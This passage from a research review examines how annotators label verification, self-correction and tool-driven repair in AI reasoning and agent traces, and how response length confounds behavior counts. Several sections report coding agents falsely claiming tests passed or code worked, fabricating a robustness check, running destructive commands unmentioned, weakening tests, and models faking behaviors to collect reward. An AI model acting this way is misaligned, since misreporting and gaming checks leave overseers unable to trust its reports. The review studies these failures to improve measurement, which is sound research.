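*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that does not depend on how a model words its checks. A language model reads a solution and marks every line that gives a candidate answer. A rule-based program then decides whether each candidate is correct. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection.

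Suppose a model working on the example problem gives 39, then 40, then 40 again. The text between 39 and the first 40 is a corrective reflection, because the answer goes from wrong to right. The text between the two 40s is confirmatory. These labels don't depend on whether the model wrote "wait" or "let me check" in between.

Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases less than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

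The extraction seems dependable. People judged 94% of 426 extracted candidates to be correct. When Kang and colleagues changed the extracting model or its prompt, the first candidate appeared at similar points in the solutions. But the human check gives little evidence about missed candidates.

The method can't detect a check that the model makes before its first candidate answer, and it counts some text that checks nothing. If a model writes "So the answer is 40" and later "The final answer is 40", the method counts a confirmatory reflection, even if the model did nothing in between. The share of corrections is also low partly because the models are strong and often get the first answer right, which leaves nothing to correct. The share of wrong candidate answers that a model later fixes would better measure how well it corrects itself.

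Other studies that look for answers or reflections rely more on wording. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits a solution at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", then looks for the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This procedure would miss an earlier wrong answer, so it can't be used to count corrections. *FoE* (2026) has a language model mark passages of explicit self-checking or self-doubt, which it describes as easy to find because of their "salient cues". That may be true of stated checks, but silent checks have no such cues.

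*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports better results for checks on intermediate steps, many of which Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect. When models checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% versus 5%). Corrections may therefore be rare but still useful.

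### Comparing a claim with the log

When a model reasons without tools, its text is usually the only evidence of a check. A tool trace also records the commands that ran and what they returned. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they pass", a program can look for the test command and read its output.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) used a script to check 18 runs from each of 14 combinations of coding agent and model. The script flagged runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. It flagged five of Gemini CLI's 18 runs and two of Claude Code's, but none for most of the other combinations. Parikh reports one count for all three problems, so the number of false claims about tests could be smaller.

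A search for a test command can miss that the agent changed the code after testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with their traces. In the benchmark's "Creation" tasks, six reports contradicted the record. In four of them, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of that code had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An annotator therefore needs to know whether the test came after the last relevant edit.

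An annotator that reads only the final report cannot notice such problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have done a "robustness check" by cataloging 30 statements in one historical text and 14 in another. The code it ran contained no catalog, only 21 scores that the agent had assigned itself. A language model that graded the report without checking it against the code gave it full marks.

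*Truthgate* (2026) found no hidden failures in 36 runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on programming tasks made impossible by contradictory tests. The researchers reran the original tests on the model's final code and compared the results with its reports. Finding none in 36 runs suggests that the true rate of hidden failures is below about 8% in that setup. These studies cover too few runs and use too many different definitions to give a general rate of false claims.

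Readers of published work often can't make the comparison themselves. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, 83% of the systems release their code, but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

### Could the check have failed?

A log can show that a test ran without showing that the test could have caught an error. In the example trace, rerunning the search from line 7 would print 40 again even if the model had typed the wrong formula. Line 9 is a better check because it calculates the value separately, and a mistake in the search would probably have shown up there.

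Agents can also weaken tests, by accident or on purpose. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened the work of four coding agents for edits that would make a test easier to pass. The task included writing new tests, and the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, so flagging every edited test file would have been useless. The screen looked for deleted assertions (the lines that state what must be true), added markers that tell the test program to skip a test, and code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. It found no instances of the last two.

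An unaltered test may still be too weak. The same study confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed to be finished but its code did badly on hidden tests. In one case, the agent said that its one test passed, which may well have been true, but its code passed none of the three hidden tests.

Some tests have the opposite fault and can't pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports experiments in which the program that ran the tests called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on every program, including a correct reference solution. This affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. An annotator shouldn't treat this kind of failure as evidence of a bug.

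Researchers can look for both faults by running a test on a correct program and on one they have deliberately broken. A useful test passes the first and fails the second. Reasoning in prose is harder to examine this way, but an annotator can still ask whether a different result would have shown the answer was wrong.

Even a check that can reject answers may rarely reject wrong ones. *ReFlect* (2026) tested nine ways of checking answers to long reasoning problems and reports that 76–98% of outcomes were wrong answers that the check marked as correct (false positives). The exact figures may be unreliable, because one of the checks supposedly had access to the correct answers and should not have approved any wrong ones.

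### Judging a model by its choices

The difference between words and actions also matters for behaviors other than checking. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to help with satisfiability problems, where the goal is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A solver can simplify a hard formula by picking one variable, setting it to true in one copy of the formula and false in another, and working on the copies separately. The model picked the variable and wrote one to three sentences explaining each choice.

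Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 388 of these explanations by strategy. The most common strategy, found in 73.5% of them, was to pick a variable that appears often in the formula. Two experts labeled the main strategy in 50 explanations. Agreement between Claude and each expert had kappas of 0.45 and 0.48, but agreement between the experts had a kappa of 0.37, so the categories were hard to apply.

Erata and colleagues also grouped 2,000 explanations by their vocabulary to see whether distinct strategies would emerge. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when texts are much closer to their own group than to any other and near 0 when the groups overlap. Well-separated groups usually score above 0.5, and the best grouping scored 0.088. The groups mostly reflected recurring phrases such as "clause frequency". This result gives the strategy labels no independent support,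 but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a model can describe one strategy in many ways.

The researchers then looked at the variables the model had picked first. About 79% were among the most frequent 10% in the formula. This fits the explanations but doesn't show that the model considered frequency, because so many variables were tied for the highest frequency that random choices would have met this standard 74% of the time. The untrained model also met it 79% of the time.

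For this reason, the paper's main claim about behavior rests on the model's choices, not its explanations, and wrong labels on the explanations would not change the evidence for it. Erata and colleagues ran each model five times on 100 formulas. Any two runs of the untrained model chose the same first variable about 70% of the time, compared with 18% for the fully trained model. The trained model solved an average of 47.4 formulas per run, but solved 53 in at least one of the five runs. The researchers link this wider coverage to the more varied choices, but note that they haven't shown that one causes the other.

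### Recording statement, act and result separately

A codebook can preserve these distinctions by replacing the single verification label with three fields. The version below is a suggestion that researchers would need to test on their own traces.

| Field | Question for the annotator | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Does the model say that it is checking, will check or has checked something? | None; plan; current check; finished check |
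| Act | Does a comparison, recalculation or tool call test a result, and could it have failed? | None; in the text; by a tool; unclear |
| Result | What did the check find, and did the model change the result it was testing? | Passed; failed and changed; failed and kept; unknown |

The annotator should also quote the statement, give the location of the act and name what it tests. Applied to the example trace, with one altered line for comparison, the codebook gives these labels:

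| Lines | Statement | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | None | None; the code in line 4 crashes before it tests anything | None |
| 7 and 8 | None | By a tool, but as a search for an answer | None |
| 9 | Current check | In the text: calculates the value for n = 40 and factors it | Passed |
| 10 | None | None | None |
| 9, if it read "I have checked this and it is right" | Finished check | None | Unknown |

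Lines 7 and 8 are a borderline case. The code tests each value of n in turn and stops at the first that gives a composite number, so it also shows that 40 is the smallest such value, which line 9 does not show. But there is no answer to check until the search ends, so the codebook should put these lines under the separate label for testing candidates.

The result field needs "failed and kept" because models sometimes keep an answer after a check fails. In the solution about averages that Zeng and colleagues present as verification and backtracking, DeepSeek-Math-7B checks whether two numbers average 42 and gets 23. It tries again, gets 27, and gives 27 as its answer, although the check has never succeeded. The answer is correct. The check failed because the model had listed the wrong multiples of 4, an error it never found. A single verification label would make this look like a successful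 check.

Separate fields let researchers count the checks a model states and the checks it performs. A shift like Qwen's would appear as fewer statements while the number of acts stayed steady, provided the annotator can recognize silent checks. For tool traces, a program can fill in part of the act field by recording whether a command ran, what it returned and whether the agent edited the code afterward. Human annotators should validate each field separately, because they will probably agree much more easily on what a model said than on what it tested.

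Researchers need to intervene on a check, not just label it, to show that it mattered to the answer. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they detected, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

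## Can a label show that a tool's output caused a correction?

An error message or a page of search results can give a model evidence that it would not get by rereading its own text, so researchers want to know whether training teaches models to act on that evidence. An annotator that labels a revision as tool-driven self-correction is claiming that the tool returned information that conflicted with the model's work, that the model then revised that work, and that the revision used the information. The annotator can't observe what caused the revision, but it can check each part of the claim separately.

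| Label | Question for the annotator | In the example trace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Did the tool return something that showed a problem with the model's work? | Line 5 reports that `isprime` is not defined. |
| Revision | Did the model change that work afterward? | Line 7 adds an import to the code of line 4. |
| Use | Did the change draw on what the tool returned? | Line 6 names the missing function and where to find it. |

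A model can change its code after an error message without using the message. It can also discuss the message at length and then leave the code as it was. A sensible response to an error can still fail, so whether the change solved the problem is a separate question.

### Repairing code

In the rollout that Feng and colleagues print, the model called an undefined function and then defined it. This rollout meets all three conditions, so it is good evidence that the trained model could respond to an error message.

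One case can't show how often the model did this or whether reinforcement learning taught it to. Feng and colleagues call the skill emergent because they had no training data meant to teach it. But before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on reasoning that included code and the interpreter's results. They screened those examples for format and correct final answers, which would not necessarily remove examples that happened to include a repair. To credit reinforcement learning, they would need to compare how often the model repaired failed code before and after that training.

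Their other measures do cover all of training. At each checkpoint, they analyzed the model's answers to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, the average number of lines of code grew almost fivefold, and code appeared earlier in the response. Responses ended up about 40% shorter than before training, at around 6,000 tokens. The model came to rely more on code, but none of these measures shows what it did when the code failed.

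The pass rate comes closest to showing that a tool's output caused a correction. Feng and colleagues calculated how often the last block of code in a response ran without an error. The rate stayed close to 100% throughout training in correct responses but declined in incorrect ones. A high rate could mean that the model repaired its errors or that it made none. If the last block runs in 98 of 100 responses, the model may have written working code at the first attempt in all 98, or its code may have crashed in 50 of them before the model fixed it. The share of failed calls that the model later repaired would distinguish these cases.

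Feng and colleagues also compared what the code was for before and after training. Doubao-1.5-pro, a ByteDance model, classified the main purpose of each piece of code from its context, and they report no human check of its labels. Their word clouds show the purposes that occurred more than once. Calculation and verification dominate, and the purposes look more varied after training. But the number of correct pieces of code on these problems also rose from about 1,000 to 5,000, so if the word clouds cover all the code, more purposes would appear at least twice even if the mix had not changed. A "verification" label also doesn't show whether the model acted on the result, because it describes only the code's purpose.

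*SimpleTIR* (2025), another study of models that reason with code, does count corrections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found "error correction" in 38.0% of responses from its own 32-billion-parameter model and in 25.8% of responses from the model that Feng and colleagues had trained. The researchers take this as a sign of more diverse reasoning. But the correction rate also depends on how often a model makes errors. Suppose one model's code fails in 30 of 100 responses and the model repairs it in 26, while another's fails in 60 and the model repairs it in 38. The second model corrects errors in more responses, but it repairs only 63% of its failures, compared with 87% for the first. The comparison also included only responses with correct final answers, so it left out most failed repairs.

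### Recovering from poor search results

Search tools rarely return an error message. More often, the results are irrelevant or ambiguous, and the agent has to notice. Shao and colleagues measure recovery from such results with an "evidence recovery function". An annotator first judges whether each set of results is sufficient to answer the query and whether it is clear. The evidence state, E, is 2 if both are true, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The function then has two parts:

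recovery turn = the first turn at which E = 2 or the final answer is correct

ERF(t) = traces with a recovery turn no later than t / all traces

An ERF of 0.6 at turn 3, for example, means that 60% of traces had recovered by then. But neither condition for recovery depends on how the agent responded to poor results. These invented traces show the consequences:

| What happens | Recovered? | Did the agent adapt? |
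|---|---|---|
| The first search returns good evidence. | Yes | No, it had no need to |
| The first search fails. The agent continues with a second search it had already planned, which succeeds. | Yes | No |
| Every search fails, and the agent answers correctly from memory. | Yes | No |
| The results mix up two people with the same name. The agent adds a profession to the query and finds good evidence. | Yes | Yes |
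| The agent adds the profession but still finds nothing, and its answer is wrong. | No | Yes |

The formula also doesn't tie the correct answer to a turn, so read literally, it places recovery at turn 1 in every trace that ends with a correct answer. Shao and colleagues probably meant the turn on which the agent answers. But when they present their results, they describe the function as tracking only good evidence, so it is unclear which version their curves show.

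The choice affects one of their conclusions. ASearcher gave the best answers and also recovered best. DeepResearcher was the weakest of the agents trained by reinforcement learning and recovered worst. Shao and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize adaptive searching. But if a correct answer counts as recovery, more accurate agents will tend to score higher on recovery even if they adapt no better. A stricter measure would take the traces in which a search returned poor results and count those in which the agent changed its query to address the problem and then retrieved good evidence.

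A second analysis by Shao and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They grouped steps by query type and tracked how long the evidence remained less than good afterward. Agents reached good evidence fastest after refining a query or asking a follow-up, while repeating a query helped very little. This connects recovery to something the agent did. However, the annotator that assigned the query types was given only the current and previous queries, not the search results, so its labels can't show whether the results prompted the change in query.

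*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) labels how an agent's reasoning uses search results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a set of results with the reasoning that immediately follows and decides whether the reasoning responds to the results or instead ignores them, contradicts them or adds unsupported claims. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, an agent called Search-R1 scored 0.564, where 1 would mean that its reasoning always passed. Claude's labels agreed with those of a second automatic judge with a kappa of 0.67, but this doesn't show that people would agree with either. Reasoning can also pass if it summarizes the results faithfully but revises nothing.

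### When no tool was needed

The "error recovery" label of Jin and colleagues covers any earlier mistake that an agent recognizes and corrects, whether or not a tool's output prompted the correction. In their example, the agent realizes that it added an irrelevant keyword, the name "Teresa Teng", to its previous search and decides to remove it. The quoted reasoning doesn't mention the search results, so the agent may have noticed the mistake because the results were odd or because it reread its query.

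The "error recovery" label also overlaps with "adaptive search", another of the four behaviors. Under the annotator's instructions, abandoning an unproductive approach is error recovery, and broadening a query that found nothing useful is adaptive search, so one change of query can easily fit both. Since the annotator only answers yes or no for the whole trace, a reader can't tell which event led to the label or whether a tool contributed to it.

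This makes changes in the label's frequency hard to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, the annotator labeled 39.7% of traces from Qwen3-1.7B as showing error recovery, averaged over three benchmarks. After ordinary outcome-based training, the share fell to 11.2%. The model may have become worse at recovering, but it may also have made fewer mistakes or stopped commenting on them.

Jin and colleagues then tried rewarding the behaviors, adding 0.1 to the reward for each of the four that appeared in a trace. Error recovery rose to 86.5%, but the model performed worse than with ordinary training. They suspect it learned to imitate the surface of the behaviors to collect the reward. A model can get the error recovery label by writing that its last search was unhelpful and trying another, even if the search was fine.

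### Cases that a careless label would merge

The cases below are invented, except the last. An annotator looking for "a change after a tool call" might label nearly all of them as tool-driven self-correction.

| Case | Conflict | Revision | Use | Tool-driven self-correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interpreter reports a missing bracket, and the model adds it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A search service times out, and the model sends the same request again. | No | No | No | No, this is a retry |
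| A search for "Mercury" returns pages about the planet, and the model adds "chemical element". | Yes, with the query | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the codebook counts queries as work |
| The model writes that its formula is wrong and starts correcting it. The output of an earlier call then arrives and shows the same mistake. | Yes | Yes | No | No, the model noticed unaided |
| A test reports an error in one function, and the model rewrites a different, unrelated one. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
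| A command fails because the program `sudo` is missing. The agent concludes that it lacks permission and moves its work to another folder. | Yes | Yes | Misread | No, the output prompted a wrong change |

Timeouts need their own rule because some have causes unrelated to the model's work, such as a briefly overloaded search service. But if the model's own code runs until it hits the time limit, the timeout is evidence that the code is too slow, and rewriting it with a faster method would be a correction.

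Researchers also have to decide whether a changed query counts as a correction. Poor results show that a query isn't working, but they may not contradict anything the model believes. Researchers who want to compare search agents with coding agents should probably give changed queries a separate label, because search agents change their queries very often.

The `sudo` case comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line. It shows why "use" needs more values than yes and no. The error message influenced what the agent did next, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. Such responses can waste many steps. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its time after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point.

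### Do people agree on these labels?

In several 2026 studies, people labeled errors and recoveries in agent traces, but little research has measured how well labelers agree on whether a revision is linked to a tool's output.

Zhao, Li and colleagues come closest. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them, then two people reviewed each complete trace and made the final decisions. Their kappas for the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on the 1,184 failed runs. These are high, but seeing the same draft may have raised their agreement. The study also doesn't give a separate kappa for whether an agent responded to an error signal.

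The study used that label to compare successful and failed runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in both (74% and 72%), but in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. The researchers conclude that acting on signals matters more than receiving them. This is plausible, but the comparison favors the successful runs. A successful run never reaches a point of no return, so the agent had the whole run to respond. In a failed run, the agent had to respond before that point, which half of the failed runs had reached by about step 12.

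Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, separate the stages of a recovery most carefully. For each of 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, they recorded when the error began, when the agent visibly recognized it, and when the agent recovered. Before labeling recovery, they wrote down what observable state would count, such as the right text appearing in the right field. Two language models labeled the traces independently, and three researchers checked every label and settled disputes by discussion, but the paper reports no agreement statistic.

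The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, 172 of them without visibly recognizing the error. In one kind of case, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then eventually picks the right product without remarking on the wasted steps. Counting every recovery as a response to a tool would overstate the tool's role in such cases. Requiring the agent to acknowledge the error would exclude all 172 recoveries, some of which may have depended on what was on the screen.

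Other studies measure agreement on related questions. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for evaluating agents on reasoning tasks, two people labeled the types of error in 42 traces, with a kappa of only 0.47. A language model's kappa with them averaged 0.54. People who disagree this much about what went wrong may also disagree about what fixed it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), human annotators marked where each failure began and where it first became visible, and cited the steps that supported each label. But the reported kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 cover only whether the agent completed the task.

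The help that leads to a correction may not come from the tool. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches coding agents and sends them guidance when they go wrong. In one example, an agent calls a tool with incorrect arguments, receives guidance, and then runs the right command. An annotator that saw only the failed call and the corrected one would attribute the correction to the error message. Agents often ignored the guidance, and this accounted for 37% of the runs that did not recover.

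### Improving attribution without rerunning the model

The most direct way to test whether an output caused a revision is to change the output and rerun the model from that point. This is often too expensive, and it is impossible if researchers have only the saved traces. They can still make labels stronger evidence about the cause in four ways.

**Aligning labels to log events.** The annotator links each conflict to a specific tool output and each revision to a specific later edit, call or passage. A program can then check that the revision came after the output, that the code changed, and whether the same error occurred again. Checking the order rules out corrections that the model began before the output arrived. This check is easy in the setups of Feng and colleagues and *SimpleTIR*, where the model waits for the real output before it continues. If an agent runs several tools at once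 or keeps writing while it waits, the log needs a timestamp for every event.

The order of events still doesn't prove a cause, since the model might have made the same change anyway. Logs can also lack the relevant event. Zhao, Li and colleagues describe a run in which a command at step 2 failed to enter the intended folder but printed no error. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

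One method requires the annotator to quote the part of the output that revealed the problem and the part of the revision that addresses it. These quotes are the most convincing evidence that the output caused the correction when the revision contains something the model could only have learned from the output, such as an unexpected value. In the example trace, the word `isprime` alone is weak evidence because the model had already used it in line 4. The new information in the output is that the function was undefined, which the import in line 7 fixes.

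A quote linking a tool's output to a correction can still mislead, because a model may mention an error message and then make a change that was already in its plan. Strictly requiring such a quote would also exclude corrections made without comment, unless the annotator can quote the changed code or action itself.

**Hiding the final outcome.** An annotator may label a change as a purposeful repair when the run succeeded, but label the same change as aimless when the run failed. To reduce this bias, researchers can remove the final answer, the score and everything after the revision. Jin and colleagues did not give their annotator the correct answer, but they gave it the whole trace, from which it could often have inferred how well the search had gone.

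Hiding later steps also removes useful evidence. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run and decide whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases. This task differs from labeling corrections, but the result suggests that some problems are hard to recognize without hindsight. One annotator could read the shortened trace and label whether the tool's output conflicted with the earlier reasoning and whether the model used that output. Another could later record whether the revision worked. Even an unbiased annotator would still judge the cause from the text.

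If tool outputs cause revisions, a model should revise its work more often after an output that conflicts with it than after one that does not. Suppose a model revises after 60% of conflicting outputs and 10% of the others. If the two situations are otherwise alike, about 50 of every 60 revisions after a conflict would not have happened without it. If the second rate is 55% instead, the conflict explains only about 5 of every 60. The annotator has to label the conflict before it sees the next step. Otherwise it may infer a conflict from the revision itself, which would make the comparison circular.

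This comparison estimates how many revisions depended on a conflict, but not which ones. The two situations may also differ in other ways, since conflicts are more common on hard problems, where a model might revise more often anyway. Comparing outputs from the same problem and the same kind of tool call reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Such differences can be misleading. For example, Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. However, the types of error an agent has already fixed are also likely to be the types it finds easy to fix.

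## Do behavior counts rise only because responses get longer?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses several times longer. A longer trace has more places where a behavior can occur, so the count can rise even if the model is no more inclined to check or backtrack at any given point. Separately, the annotator has more text to mislabel. In published results, length could explain almost all of some increases in behavior counts, but other increases are far too large for length alone to explain.

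### Counts, rates and shares

Take one trace from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 2 | 8 |
| Tokens | 600 | 4,800 |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The count has quadrupled while the rate has halved, so the late model checks more per problem but less often relative to how much it writes.

Presence labels have the same problem. If each step has the same independent chance p of containing a check, the share of traces with at least one check depends on the number of steps n:

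share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% chance of containing a check, 18.5% of four-step traces contain at least one, compared with 64.2% of 20-step traces. At 100 steps the share is 99.4%, so it would barely rise even if the model checked twice as often.

Zeng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, while the shares of responses with verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold. By the formula above, if 10% of the early responses contained a check, making responses four times longer without changing the rate of checks per token would raise the share to 34%. Length alone could therefore produce roughly the increase they found. The comparison is loose, because they averaged the lengths over six benchmarks and labeled behaviors on only one.

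Length can't explain the reported rise in verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B, from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. If these behaviors occurred at a constant rate per unit of length, responses would have to become about 69 times longer for the share to rise from 1% to 50%.

In most of the Qwen2.5 models, responses grew longer without a matching rise in behaviors such as self-reflection. This suggests that longer responses don't necessarily contain more of every behavior. But in the larger Qwen models, the share started high and had little room to rise.

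### How much longer, and why?

Liu and colleagues compared the response lengths of DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same 500 mathematics questions. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning.

| Average length in characters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect responses | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Both kinds of response became about eight times longer. If the number of checks per character had stayed constant, the number of checks would also have grown about eightfold. Correct responses probably grew longer partly because the trained model also solved many questions that the base model had got wrong, and harder questions tend to need longer answers.

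Researchers often interpret such growth as a sign that the model has learned to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that some of it comes from the training objective. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then divides by the response's length, so every token in a response receives this weight:

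weight = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards × response length)

Suppose two wrong responses both score one standard deviation below average. Each token gets a weight of −0.002 if the response has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. Training therefore favors long responses among wrong answers and short ones among correct answers. Short correct answers are favored because dividing by a smaller token count gives each token a larger positive weight.

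Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO and compared the result, Dr. GRPO, with the original on a small Qwen model. Responses grew at first under both versions, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this later growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. So at least some of the usual growth in length does not come from better reasoning.

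They also found the division by length in five public implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. One of these is verl, the library that Gandhi and colleagues used to train their Countdown models, so the same bias may have affected response lengths in that study.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, attribute the growth in length to the opposite choice, leaving out the division by length. They first trained a trillion-parameter model without the division so that long correct responses would have more influence. The responses became too long and full of redundant steps, so the researchers restored the division in a later stage. They changed other parts of the training at the same time, so their evidence about the division is weaker than Liu and colleagues' direct comparison. The effect may also depend on whether a model's long responses are mostly right or mostly wrong.

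Both teams agree that training can lengthen responses without much benefit. When Tang and colleagues raised the length limit for a smaller model from about 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the responses became much longer, but the reward improved only slightly.

### Following rates through training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report behaviors per 1,000 tokens at each checkpoint, separately for correct and incorrect traces. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps to imitate about 20,000 long solutions to mathematics problems. This is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same. The table shows some of the model's results on graduate-level science questions.

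| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Verification, correct / incorrect | Backtracking, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.8% | 1,000 | 3.33 / 3.04 | 0.44 / 0.77 |
| 20 | 28.3% | 23,100 | 8.00 / 2.89 | 4.00 / 12.59 |
| 40 | 39.2% | 19,700 | 8.28 / 3.59 | 14.73 / 25.71 |
| 160 | 52.7% | 12,600 | 6.57 / 3.94 | 8.35 / 20.37 |
| 640 | 63.3% | 9,000 | 6.09 / 5.30 | 9.24 / 9.93 |

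Over all of training, the rate of verification in correct traces nearly doubled, from 3.33 to 6.09, while the average trace became nine times longer. If correct traces were of average length, the number of verifications per trace rose about 16-fold, mostly because the traces got longer. Verification did become more frequent relative to the amount of text, but a plot of raw counts would greatly exaggerate the change.

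Count and rate can move in opposite directions. Between steps 20 and 640, backtracking in correct traces rose from 4.00 to 9.24 per 1,000 tokens. Under the same assumption about length, the count per trace fell from about 92 to 83.

The split by correctness matters because accuracy also changed. At step 20, correct traces had a much higher rate of verification than incorrect ones. If both rates had not changed while accuracy rose to its final level, the average over all traces would still have increased from 4.3 to 6.1. The split doesn't remove every such effect, because the correct traces at a late checkpoint probably include harder questions than those at an early one.

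The labels in the table come from keyword matching. For instance, "wait", "mistake" and "wrong" count as backtracking, and "check" and "verify" count as verification. A model that dismisses a multiple-choice option as wrong would raise the backtracking rate even if it hadn't abandoned an approach. For science questions, "rule out" is a keyword for both verification and strategy switching.

Dividing behavior counts by response length doesn't correct labels that count repetition as verification. In one trace that Ren and colleagues describe, a much smaller model writes "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it runs out of tokens. This trace would have a very high rate of verification, although the model makes no progress.

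### Cases where length and behavior separate

Response length alone does not explain every change in behavior counts. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, a model wrote longer traces on physics problems but backtracked less, an average of 14.4 times per trace, down from 24.2.

Reinforcement learning on the same model barely changed the average trace length, which went from 7,148 to 7,136 tokens, or the average number of backtracking instances, which went from 24.2 to 23.9. But the trained model wrote longer traces when its answer was correct, and its backtracking shifted toward the problems it could solve. A single curve for all traces would not have shown this.

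Prompts can also separate behavior counts from response length. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, asked a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions either to think more or to consider alternatives. Asking it to think more produced the longest traces, with 651 tokens on average instead of 488 at the first stage of training. Asking it to consider alternatives produced shorter traces than asking it to think more, but raised backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens. Neither request made the model more accurate.

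Other researchers have trained models to write less. In *AALC* (2025), all four behaviors labeled by GPT-4o became less frequent as responses got shorter. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), the proportion of backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while verification and enumeration stayed stable and subgoal setting rose slightly. Length alone would not explain why only backtracking fell, unless the stable behaviors were so common that even a short response usually contained them.

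The change in behavior may also be causing the change in length, rather than the reverse. *AALC* attributes the shorter responses mainly to the removal of redundant behaviors. On that account, the model writes less because it checks less.

### Training on longer traces

The same uncertainty affects experiments that use labels to choose training data. Jin and colleagues trained models to imitate web-search traces before reinforcement learning. They compared several ways of choosing those traces, including one that required all four of their target behaviors. The scores below are Qwen3-1.7B's averages on three web-search benchmarks after both training stages.

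| Traces for the first stage | Average steps per trace | Number of traces | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.9 |
| Random sample | 4.6 | 4,300 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers only | 3.9 | 5,100 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviors | 6.8 | 2,900 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviors, correct answers only | 5.9 | 3,400 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviors, incorrect answers only | 7.6 | 2,600 | 23.5 |

Every set contained about 20,000 steps, and each step was one training example, so the number of examples can't explain why one model did better than another.

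The design did not control for trace length. Requiring four behaviors favors long traces, because each extra step is another chance for a missing behavior to appear. If each behavior had an independent 20% chance of occurring in any step, 12% of four-step traces would contain all four, compared with 48% of eight-step traces. The model may therefore have learned from these traces to search for longer, whatever the behaviors contributed. Indeed, training on the traces with all four behaviors increased its number of steps and searches more than training on the random sample did.

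Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on incorrect traces scored lower than the one trained on correct traces (9.3 versus 11.3), but afterward their scores were almost the same (23.5 versus 23.6). Jin and colleagues conclude that the behaviors matter more than whether the answers are right. That is plausible, but the incorrect traces were also longer, and the extra length could have made up for the wrong answers.

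Some evidence suggests that length is not the whole explanation. The correct traces without a behavior requirement were the shortest, yet they led to a better score than the random sample. But these differences are small, and a difference of a point may be noise, since the mixed set with all four behaviors scored about a point below both its correct-only and incorrect-only versions. A more direct test would add a set of traces that also averaged 6.8 steps but lacked the behaviors.

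### The filler-text control

Gandhi and colleagues included a control for length. Before reinforcement learning on Countdown, they trained some models on solutions in which meaningless placeholder text replaced the reasoning. The placeholder text was as long as the reasoning in the solutions that showed all four behaviors. A second control had no reasoning.

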